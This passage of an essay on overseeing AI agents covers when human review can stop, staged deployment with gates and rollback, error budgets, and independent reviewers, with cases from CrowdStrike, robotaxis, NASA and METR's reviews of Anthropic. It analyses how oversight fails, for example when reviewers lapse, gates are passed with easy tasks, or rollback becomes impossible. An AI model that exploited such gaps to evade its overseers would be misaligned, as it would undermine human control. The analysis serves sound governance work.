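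The most misleading records come from supervised work. Suppose an agent has proposed 10,000 database changes, engineers have stopped 40 that would have lost data, and no data has been lost. That clean record belongs to the agent and engineers together, so it is the right one for deciding whether to keep the current arrangement. But when an organisation is deciding whether to remove the engineers, the 40 stopped changes count as failures. The agent's own failure rate is 0.4%, so at sixty changes a day it would lose data about every four days without the engineers.

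In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a promotion rule that counts corrections this way. An agent gains autonomy in a skill only if people are correcting it less often than before, the correction rate is below a fixed limit and a person authorises the change. They warn that the rate can fall because reviewers have stopped checking, and recommend planted tests. If those tests showed that Tarn's engineers catch only half of the bad changes, the engineers would probably have missed about 40 in addition to the 40 they caught.

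But not every intervention prevents harm. Zhao and colleagues note that safety drivers sometimes take over from a self-driving car because they are nervous, and sometimes miss a danger and avoid harm only by luck. Companies that report takeovers as a measure of safety have a reason to reduce takeovers instead of danger. It is better to work out afterwards what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, and count only the interventions that prevented harm.

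Judging how much a record without incidents proves requires detailed logs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record a failure without showing whether the software raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. It finds that such logs can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use them cautiously.

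### When review may stop

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a rule for when people can stop checking an AI system's work. Suppose it takes *k* minutes on average to find an error, *R* minutes to repair it, and *c* minutes to deal with the consequences if nobody finds it. If a proportion *q* of outputs contain an error, the first minute of checking finds one with probability of about *q*/*k*, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when *q* is above:

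*k*/(*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but ten hours to deal with later. The tolerable error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Nobody knows the system's true error rate, so the user has to check enough outputs to show that it is below the tolerable rate. By the rule of three, that takes about 3/*q* audits that find no error, where *q* is now the tolerable rate. Here that means 352 audits, all on the same kind of task.

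The table applies the rule to three kinds of error, with the same times for finding and repairing them.

| Cost of an error that gets through | Tolerable error rate | Clean audits needed | Time at 60 tasks a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 10% | 29 | Half a day |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 | 6 days |
| 10,000 hours | 0.0008% | About 360,000 | 16 years |

For the most serious errors, no company could wait for a long enough record, but it can make those errors less damaging. If a tested backup cut the hours lost to a deleted database from 10,000 to ten, Tarn would need six days of clean audits instead of 16 years. Because the rule compares only averages, a company should be stricter about any loss that could put it out of business.

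A team that bore only a fifth of the ten hours, like the refund team described earlier, would stop checking after 65 clean audits instead of 352.

Failures must also stay in the record. An agent that makes errors in 1% of tasks has about a 3% chance of passing 352 audits in a row. If the team starts a new record after every failure, that agent will eventually pass. After one failure, the team should instead extend the same record to about 560 audits.

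Trusting a system too much does more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's model, with the same times as before and an error rate well above the tolerable one, a worker who believes the system is ten times more accurate than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one who believes it is ten times less accurate loses about seven. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on briefs containing figures from company filings. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked far fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This result fits the model, although people may behave differently from an AI reviewer.

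### The cost of waiting too long

When errors are frequent, minor and reversible, a short record is enough. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 1.6 million crash-free miles would show that self-driving cars match the human rate for reported crashes, as opposed to deaths. Their fleet of 100 cars could drive that distance in a month. Many agents' tasks are more like this, and a company that required 30,000 clean attempts before letting an agent delete temporary files would waste its engineers' time.

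Withholding autonomy can also be the more dangerous choice. Suppose Tarn's engineers make a harmful mistake in one of every 500 database changes, while the agent would do so in one of every 1,000. Tarn could require 1,500 changes without a harmful mistake as evidence that the agent is no worse than its engineers. But the agent would have only a 22% chance of passing, so Tarn would probably reject a system that makes half as many mistakes as its engineers do. A longer test that allows a few failures would be less likely to reject the agent wrongly. Kalra and Paddock describe the same danger for self-driving cars. If tests fail to detect that the cars are safer, human drivers will go on causing deaths that the cars could have prevented.

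Reviewers can also cause harm by treating the upper bound as the most likely failure rate. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for certain rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Their best estimate of that rate, which drew on expert knowledge of the test, gave 5.3%. The upper bound, though meant to be cautious, would have made her doctors take the result less seriously.

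## Staged deployment with gates, limits and rollback

Staged deployment lets a company widen an agent's autonomy in small steps, and limit the harm each step could do, when it cannot gather enough evidence beforehand. A gate separates each stage from the next. It is a decision point with criteria fixed in advance. If the evidence is bad, the company rolls the system back to an earlier version or a lower level of autonomy. Software companies have released new versions in stages for years, and California applies a similar method to self-driving cars.

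### The parts of a gate

People should settle the terms of a gate before the stage begins, because afterwards the team has results to defend. The terms answer six questions:

1. What may the agent do in this stage, on how many machines or customers, and how many times a day?
2. What evidence would justify the next stage? The answer should state how many tasks, of which kinds, and how many failures are acceptable.
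3. Who decides? This should be a named person who does not gain from a yes.
4. What is the latest date for the decision?
5. Which signals send the agent back at once, without a meeting?
6. What happens if the date passes and nobody has decided?

During the stage, software should enforce the limits. When the stage ends, the person named in the third answer compares the record with the second answer, then lets the agent advance, extends the stage or sends the agent back. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes recording who decided to widen an agent's limits each time it happens, and allowing only people to replace a model or disable a safeguard.

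The fifth question is the hardest because people have to imagine failures that have not happened yet. Barkett and colleagues recommend a pre-mortem, in which people work out before deployment what chain of decisions could plausibly lead to a failure. Each decision in that chain suggests a signal to watch for.

### Three stages at Tarn

Suppose Tarn wants its maintenance agent to edit customer records without approval. The agent has a new model and a new tool, so the risk officer treats it as a new system. She counts an edit as harmful if it would lose or corrupt data, even if an engineer stops it. Permanent deletions always need approval.

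| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the agent makes alone | None | 12 of the 60 a day, which software picks at random | All 60 a day |
| What engineers check | All 60, beforehand | 48 beforehand, the other 12 the next morning | A random 12, the next morning |
| Evidence needed to advance or renew | 600 edits, none harmful, and engineers catch 18 of 20 planted faults | 1,500 more edits, none harmful | Audit results from the whole period |
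| Decision due | Day 20 | Day 35 of the stage | Day 90 of the stage |
| Signal for rollback | Not needed | One harmful edit made alone, or one failed undo | Two harmful edits in 30 days, or one failed undo |
| If nobody decides | Stays in stage 1 | Returns to stage 1 | Returns to stage 2 |

In the second week of stage 1, an engineer stops an edit that would have merged two customers' accounts. Under the terms, one harmful edit extends the stage from 600 edits to 950, which keeps the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.5%. The agent reaches 950 on day 16 without another harmful edit, and the engineers catch 19 of the 20 planted faults. The risk officer approves stage 2, in which the agent will make 300 edits alone. Even at the upper bound, she would expect only one or two of these to be harmful, and Tarn can undo them.

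Stage 2 takes 25 days and produces no harmful edits. The total is now 2,450 edits, one of them harmful, which puts the upper bound on the rate of harmful edits at about 0.2%. In 90 days of stage 3, the agent would make 5,400 edits, of which about two would be harmful at the observed rate and about ten at the upper bound. The morning audit covers one edit in five, so Tarn would probably learn of most harmful edits from a customer. The risk officer has to decide whether Tarn could tolerate ten corrupted records in a quarter. She approves stage 3 on condition that Tarn keeps the old version of every record for 30 days. If she had thought ten was too many, the agent should have stayed in stage 2 despite passing its test.

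### What happens when nobody decides

On day 90 the risk officer is on leave and nobody has renewed the permission, so the agent's credential for unapproved edits expires and the agent returns to stage 2. The engineers go back to approving 48 edits a day, which takes about 16 minutes. The head of operations, who wants those 16 minutes back, now has a reason to get the evidence reviewed.

If the agent instead advanced on a set date unless someone objected, the objector would have to find the evidence and argue the case for stopping, probably against colleagues with a deadline. Thiokol's engineers faced this burden of proof the night before the *Challenger* launch. Missing evidence would then count in favour of autonomy, whereas it counts against autonomy if the permission lapses by default.

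Advancing a deployment automatically can still be reasonable when it depends on a positive result. For example, a release tool might move a new version to more machines once it has measured enough traffic and found no more errors than before. If the tool can undo the change in seconds, asking a person to approve it would add little. But the tool has to treat missing data as a failure, because a version that has received no traffic will have no errors.

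Permission expiry can become a formality if someone signs each quarterly renewal without checking it, as Tarn's risk officer once did with her form. Requiring new evidence for each renewal makes this harder. People must also be able to handle the workload when permissions expire. An agent that lost its permissions halfway through a repair, or at night with one engineer on duty, could cause the kind of damage the rule was meant to prevent. Tarn could set permissions to expire on weekday mornings, after the current task finishes and with two weeks' warning.

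### Partial releases and error budgets

Changes cause roughly 70% of outages in running software, according to *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018). Engineers therefore often release a new version to a small share of machines or users first and compare the results with those still on the old version. They call this a canary release.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If everyone receives it, 20% of all requests fail. If it is first released as a canary that handles only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail while engineers find the problem. Google advises against evaluating a release by replacing the whole system and comparing results before and after, because something else may have changed in the meantime. It also advises running one canary at a time, so that two changes do not distort each other's results.

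The canary has to be large enough, and run for long enough, to receive a representative mix of requests. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary release at a quiet hour could miss them. Google suggests using perhaps a dozen measurements at most, and choosing ones that reflect problems users would notice. If noisy measurements keep raising false alarms, operators start to ignore the canary or switch it off, much as users do with approval prompts.

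An error budget sets how many failures a service may have before its developers must stop releasing changes. In Thurgood's example, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and aims for 99.9% of them to succeed has a budget of 1,000 errors. If the service has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do, the chief technology officer decides.

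A canary release slows the rate at which a faulty version uses up the error budget. If the faulty version in Google's example ran on all of Thurgood's service, it would use up the four-week budget in under three and a half hours, compared with almost three days if it ran on 5% of traffic.

The budget also counters production pressure, because a team that releases careless changes can no longer release anything. Google Cloud (2018) recommends measuring the budget over a rolling period rather than a fixed one. If the budget resets on the first of each month, an outage on the 30th would block releases for a day, while the same outage on the 2nd could block them for four weeks. Teams can also respond in steps. In a policy Google Cloud describes, reliability engineers first receive an automatic alert, then ask the developers for help, and block releases only when the 30-day budget is gone and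 nobody has found the cause.

An error budget suits failures that are frequent and roughly similar in harm. A failed page load and a deleted database would each count as one error, so a company running agents needs separate limits for serious harms, with a limit of zero for some of them. Agents' failures are also harder to detect. A web server usually returns an error code when it fails, but an agent can write the wrong address into a customer's record without triggering one. Tarn's morning audits are meant to find failures that automatic measurements would miss.

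### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. The crashes affected organisations including airlines, banks and hospitals.

CrowdStrike already used staged releases, but not for the type of update that was faulty. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of its program went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was "Rapid Response Content", a file that defines the suspicious behaviour the program looks for. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data, not code, and released them without stages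 so that it could respond quickly to new kinds of attack.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. The definition for one type of file listed 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first files accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never read it. On 19 July a new file required a particular value there, and the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. An automatic validator had passed the file because it was written on the assumption that the program would supply all 21.

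CrowdStrike based the release on a stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the success of four earlier files of the same type. Those files could not have revealed the fault because none of them used the 21st value. Even in a fair test, four successes would not rule out a failure rate of about 50%.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Staff had to fix many of them by hand. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the same machines and waited for them to report back, roughly 85,000 would have crashed. The fault took effect almost immediately, so the wait could have been short.

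CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period at each step and a rollback if problems appear. It also tests every new file individually, whereas it previously relied on testing the general type. By July 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers could stay on a chosen version of the content and schedule updates later for critical machines than for test machines. The program can also detect repeated crashes and put the computer into a safe mode, which addresses the difficulty of repairing machines after a rollback. CrowdStrike gives no count of the faults the new stages have caught.

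The exemption was based on file type, when it should have been based on whether a bad file could crash the machine. Companies could make the same mistake with AI agents if they release new models in stages but send new prompts, skills and settings to every copy at once.

### Removing the driver from self-driving cars

For a self-driving car, the largest step is removing the person who can take over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. A company has to apply for each permit, so it does not advance just because nobody objected.

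In August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, although city officials had objected. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and it did. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars but let it continue testing with safety drivers.

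The DMV said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology and had not at first shown officials footage of the dragging. Cruise said it had played them the full video. An investigation that Cruise commissioned found that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The state could return Cruise to an earlier stage of deployment, but it depended on the company for the evidence that would trigger that rollback.

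Waymo continued to expand in 2026, preparing to remove the human supervisor in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Begeek's *Les robotaxis de Waymo avancent vers une autonomie complète* (2026) describes how employees would take the first driverless rides in these cities before the public could. Aere (2026) reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* that Waymo had its final approval for San Diego by late August.

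Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in California as a separate step in November 2025, after years of testing. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that incidents in construction zones in May 2026 led to a restriction and corrective work, and that freeway rides returned gradually from late July. It also reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and that in another incident a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

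Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing, so the DMV was acting on near misses. It withdrew autonomy only on freeways, where they happened. Waymo can still test there with a specialist behind the wheel and carry passengers on ordinary streets. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. However, it was the second such restriction in a year, so the work after the first had evidently not solved the problem.

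Waymo also publishes a lot of evidence, reporting 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so the older miles are less informative about today's cars. A car can also be much safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous in one uncommon situation, as the DMV's decision illustrates.

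Tesla has moved faster on less public evidence. It opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) tentatively reports that the whole fleet there appeared to be running without supervisors by August 2026. In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla carried passengers with no safety monitor in the car, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). All seven are in Texas or Florida.

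Tesla announced on 3 September that its robotaxi fleet had passed a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July, as James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. A mileage total does not show how safe those miles were. Even a million miles without a crash would fall short of the 1.6 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that the fleet matches the human rate of reported crashes. If nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would still be about 275 times the human rate. Tesla owners have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software, but the safety record of those miles depends on the driver as well as the software.

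### Weaknesses and their remedies

A team can pass a gate by giving the agent easy tasks. To avoid this, Tarn's software picks the edits at random, so neither the engineers nor the agent can choose simple ones. The gate's terms can also require a minimum number of each difficult kind of task. After the May restriction, for example, the test for returning to freeways could have required a set number of active construction closures, with temporary signs and police directing traffic, before any passenger got in.

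Rare harms are much harder to catch in small stages. If Tarn's agent corrupts a record once in 10,000 edits on average, it has a 78% chance of completing the 2,450 edits in the first two stages without corrupting any. Simulated tests can cover some rare situations, and backups can reduce the damage, but a small stage cannot show that a rare harm will not occur at full scale.

Rollback stops future actions but may not repair past ones. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion for deciding how much autonomy to allow, because it "converts an error into a cost". Companies can make some actions reversible, for example by holding a payment or deletion for a day before it takes effect. A stage that relies on rollback should not include actions that companies can neither delay nor undo, such as publishing a customer's private data.

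Dependence on the system can also make rollback impossible. Once Tarn's night shift had shrunk from three people to one, a rollback would have required two people whom Tarn no longer employed. An organisation can prevent this by making staffing part of the stage and keeping enough people to run the previous one until the agent has completed, say, two renewals. Tarn could also switch the agent back for one day a month to check whether the engineers can still do the work. Ghanem similarly recommends regular practice without the AI system. Both measures reduce the savings the agent was meant to provide, so production pressure will work against them.

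Slow gates encourage people to bypass them and can make each release more dangerous. Google Cloud warns from experience that if developers keep writing new features during a freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows. The team should use a freeze to make repairs, then release the waiting changes in small groups.

Urgent changes need a faster route through the stages. Thurgood's policy sensibly exempts security fixes from a freeze, since delaying them could leave customers open to attack. But CrowdStrike's faulty file was itself a security update. An urgent fix can skip the queue and still go to 1% of machines ten minutes before the rest. For decisions that cannot wait for a person, Ghanem proposes setting limits in advance. For instance, a security agent might be allowed to block suspicious connections immediately, provided that each block expires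 automatically and a person later checks a sample of them.

### Evidence that staging reduces harm

A fault that reaches 1% of machines does less damage than the same fault reaching all of them, provided someone notices it in time. There is less evidence on how often people do. In Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users. Google helped to build the tool Waze uses, and the estimate depends on judging what would have happened without canary releases. Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports significant reliability improvements at CloudKitchens, where more than 80% of service releases use canaries. Both companies are describing their own systems, and neither account includes a comparison group.

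There is even less evidence on staged deployment of AI agents. Cheng and colleagues propose four stages, from an agent that only advises to one that acts within set limits, with rollback available throughout. They illustrate the proposal with an agent that answers customers' email, but say the example is neither a real deployment nor an evaluation. Ghanem presents the central claims of his framework as hypotheses for others to test.

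The evidence from self-driving cars does not settle the question either. Cruise and Waymo went through the same permit process in the same city with very different results, so the permits alone cannot explain Waymo's record. Suspending Cruise's permits took its driverless cars off the road 22 days after a serious injury, but nobody can count the crashes this prevented.

A company could get better evidence by randomly choosing which of its low-risk changes go out in stages and which go to everyone at once, then comparing the harm. It could also work out at which stage, if any, each of its past failures would have triggered a rollback. It should write down the rollback signals before looking at those failures, because almost any failure looks easy to detect once its cause is known.

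## Independent reviewers, waivers and the power to stop

Someone at every gate has to be able to refuse approval. Tarn's risk officer works outside the engineering department, but that alone does not make her independent. If operations pays for her time, the head of operations can cut her hours. If she knows only what the engineers tell her, she will approve whatever they describe. If the head of operations can overrule her when a customer is waiting, she can only advise.

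An independent reviewer needs a separate budget, a manager who is not responsible for delivery, direct access to logs and staff, and the power to refuse approval without being overruled by the delivery manager. If one of these is missing, the others can become ineffective. NASA's outside safety inspectors lacked information before *Challenger*, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to make good use of its power to refuse certification of the 737 MAX.

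Barkett and colleagues want AI laboratories to let safety staff halt a deployment without being overridden by managers who are under pressure to ship. They also want safety staff to report their findings outside the company. Reviewers make mistakes, so a company also needs an appeals process. At Tarn, the head of operations could appeal to the chief executive, who is responsible for both accidents and deadlines and would have to explain the decision in writing. The agent would keep its old permissions until the chief executive decided.

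### NASA's technical authority after *Columbia*

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, examined how NASA was organised as well as the foam strikes. It concluded that a programme manager, who has to consider cost and schedule, should not also control the technical requirements and the power to waive them. It recommended a separate technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

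One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme the US Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under SUBSAFE, a programme manager can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has found acceptable. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Navy also improved its materials, welding and inspections, so the lower losses cannot be attributed to the separation of powers alone.

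NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to oversee particular technical fields. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, replaced this system with one based on the engineering departments at NASA's field centres. NASA's later rules kept much of what the board wanted. Programmes do not control the funding of the people who hold technical authority, and a waiver needs the agreement of whoever owns the requirement. But if a programme manager and a technical authority disagree, the manager may proceed "at risk" while the dispute moves up the hierarchy, as long as the next level of management knows.

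Proceeding at risk may be tolerable in designing a spacecraft, where being wrong usually means wasted work. It would be a poor rule for an AI agent with access to live systems, because the agent could cause damage before anyone settled the dispute.

The arrangement faced an early test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam might come off part of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle retired. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal because they accepted that the crew would have a refuge. The shuttle returned safely, but one flight is not enough evidence to tell who was right.

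This was a clear improvement on *Challenger* because the objections reached the top of the agency and Griffin publicly took responsibility for rejecting them. But he was also responsible for the schedule and cited it as one of his reasons, so he was not an independent reviewer in the sense used here.

### Waivers

A waiver is recorded permission to proceed without meeting a safety requirement. Organisations need waivers because some requirements turn out to be wrong or impossible to meet in time. Without a waiver procedure, people would probably break those requirements and leave no record.

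Suppose Tarn requires an automatic backup before every change to the customer database, and the backup system fails during a busy week. A good waiver would list the changes the agent may still make, explain why they cannot wait, and require an engineer to copy the affected records by hand. The risk officer would sign it, because she owns the requirement, and it would expire after seven days. A second extension would need the chief executive's signature. At NASA, by contrast, the same project manager waived the O-ring launch constraint for six flights in a row.

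The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 shuttle components in the most critical category, where a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Many of the waivers were unavoidable, since engineers cannot build a backup for every part of a spacecraft. Their age is more worrying than their number, because the shuttle and the knowledge about it had changed since the older waivers were last reviewed.

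A rising number of waivers is still a useful warning. Either the requirements no longer fit the work or the system is moving away from them, and someone should find out which. It also means the organisation is running several risks at once that reviewers accepted one at a time. A waiver for missing backups and another for a broken alarm might each be reasonable, but together they could let an agent destroy data without anyone noticing or being able to restore it.

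Managers can reduce the number of open waivers by weakening the requirement so that nobody needs one. Tarn should therefore track changes to its requirements alongside the number and age of its open waivers. Having no open waivers may also mean that people have stopped requesting them.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, allows senior approval to be waived in urgent cases. Under the January 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention normally needs this approval before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide at both stages, with the under secretary for research at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Some systems are exempt, such as human-supervised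 defences that shoot down missiles approaching a ship or base.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but may not waive the legal review. It is good that one check cannot be skipped and that a waiver needs a signature from someone senior to the reviewers. However, the clause sets no expiry date for waivers. A weapon could enter service in an emergency and stay there because forces had come to depend on it, as Tarn came to depend on its agent after cutting the night shift. The reviewers are also senior officials in the department that wants the weapon, and one of them oversees weapons buying, so the directive ensures their seniority more than their independence.

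### Written answers to dissent

Barkett and colleagues point out that in all three of their cases, people followed proper procedure both in raising concerns and in overruling them. They recommend that organisations record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure.

In outline, NASA's current rules give someone who disagrees with a decision three options: accept it, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. For a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their different positions and reasons, and their recommendations. The document then goes to the next level of management, and if necessary to the administrator. Writing down the agreed facts first can reveal that the two sides are working from different data. It might also have helped Roger Boisjoly, who could not quantify his concern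 about cold O-rings on the spot.

At Tarn, an engineer who objected to a new permission would be entitled to a written reply before the permission took effect, with a copy to the risk officer. This right to a reply would not give anyone a veto. Each reply would take the head of operations perhaps half an hour. The file would keep the objections that turned out to be wrong as well as those that proved right, so a later investigator could compare them.

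People will not use the procedure if it damages their careers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch *Challenger*. Thiokol demoted him after he testified about that night's discussion, then reversed the demotion when members of Congress objected, and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Few employees can expect Congress to intervene, so a company could require someone outside the objector's management chain to approve any dismissal, demotion or transfer of that person in the year after the objection.

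### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over separate subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

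OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

According to both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks. This could improve assessments if specialists work more closely with the systems they assess. But unless Jain's office brings warnings together, it could also make them harder to connect, which was already a problem before the Hugging Face attack. Neither account establishes whether anyone in the new structure can stop a launch over the objections of the people responsible for it, which matters more for oversight than whether the team keeps its name.

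### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed Anthropic's models and safety reports several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. METR's access then grew considerably, but Anthropic kept some control over what METR could publish. The table draws on METR's September summary (2026), its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

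| Published | Subject | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The model Mythos 5.1, before release | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto or redact it; made no redactions |
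| 5 November | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For the November assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

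METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the public report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally consistent with the central estimate, but it understated the acceleration by omitting how close that estimate was to two.

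The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a stronger reading from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed".

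Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was assessing. But the redactions meant readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that they made the work harder to check. One solution would be to show the full text to a regulator or others who do not work for a competitor. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

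Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks cannot remove their supervisors.

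The criticism that METR is too close to Anthropic is weaker after November, because METR published conclusions that conflicted with Anthropic's public wording, but the point about authority still stands. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic gives METR's team access similar to an employee's, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They have much better information than outside reviewers usually get, but no power to refuse. Their review of the July models also came out 16 weeks after the date it covered, which was too late to gate those models, though it could inform later decisions.

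Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that elects a majority of the board, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would give an outside reviewer a way to stop AI-produced work that the people responsible cannot explain. Auditors would first study the code and records without telling those people, then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Staff could use AI in the meeting to find and display material, but not to answer questions. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

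If none of the reviewers understands an important part of the work, the work fails and is put on hold. The hold also covers versions for internal use, and an appeal does not lift it. Missing the meeting leads to the same hold. These rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed.

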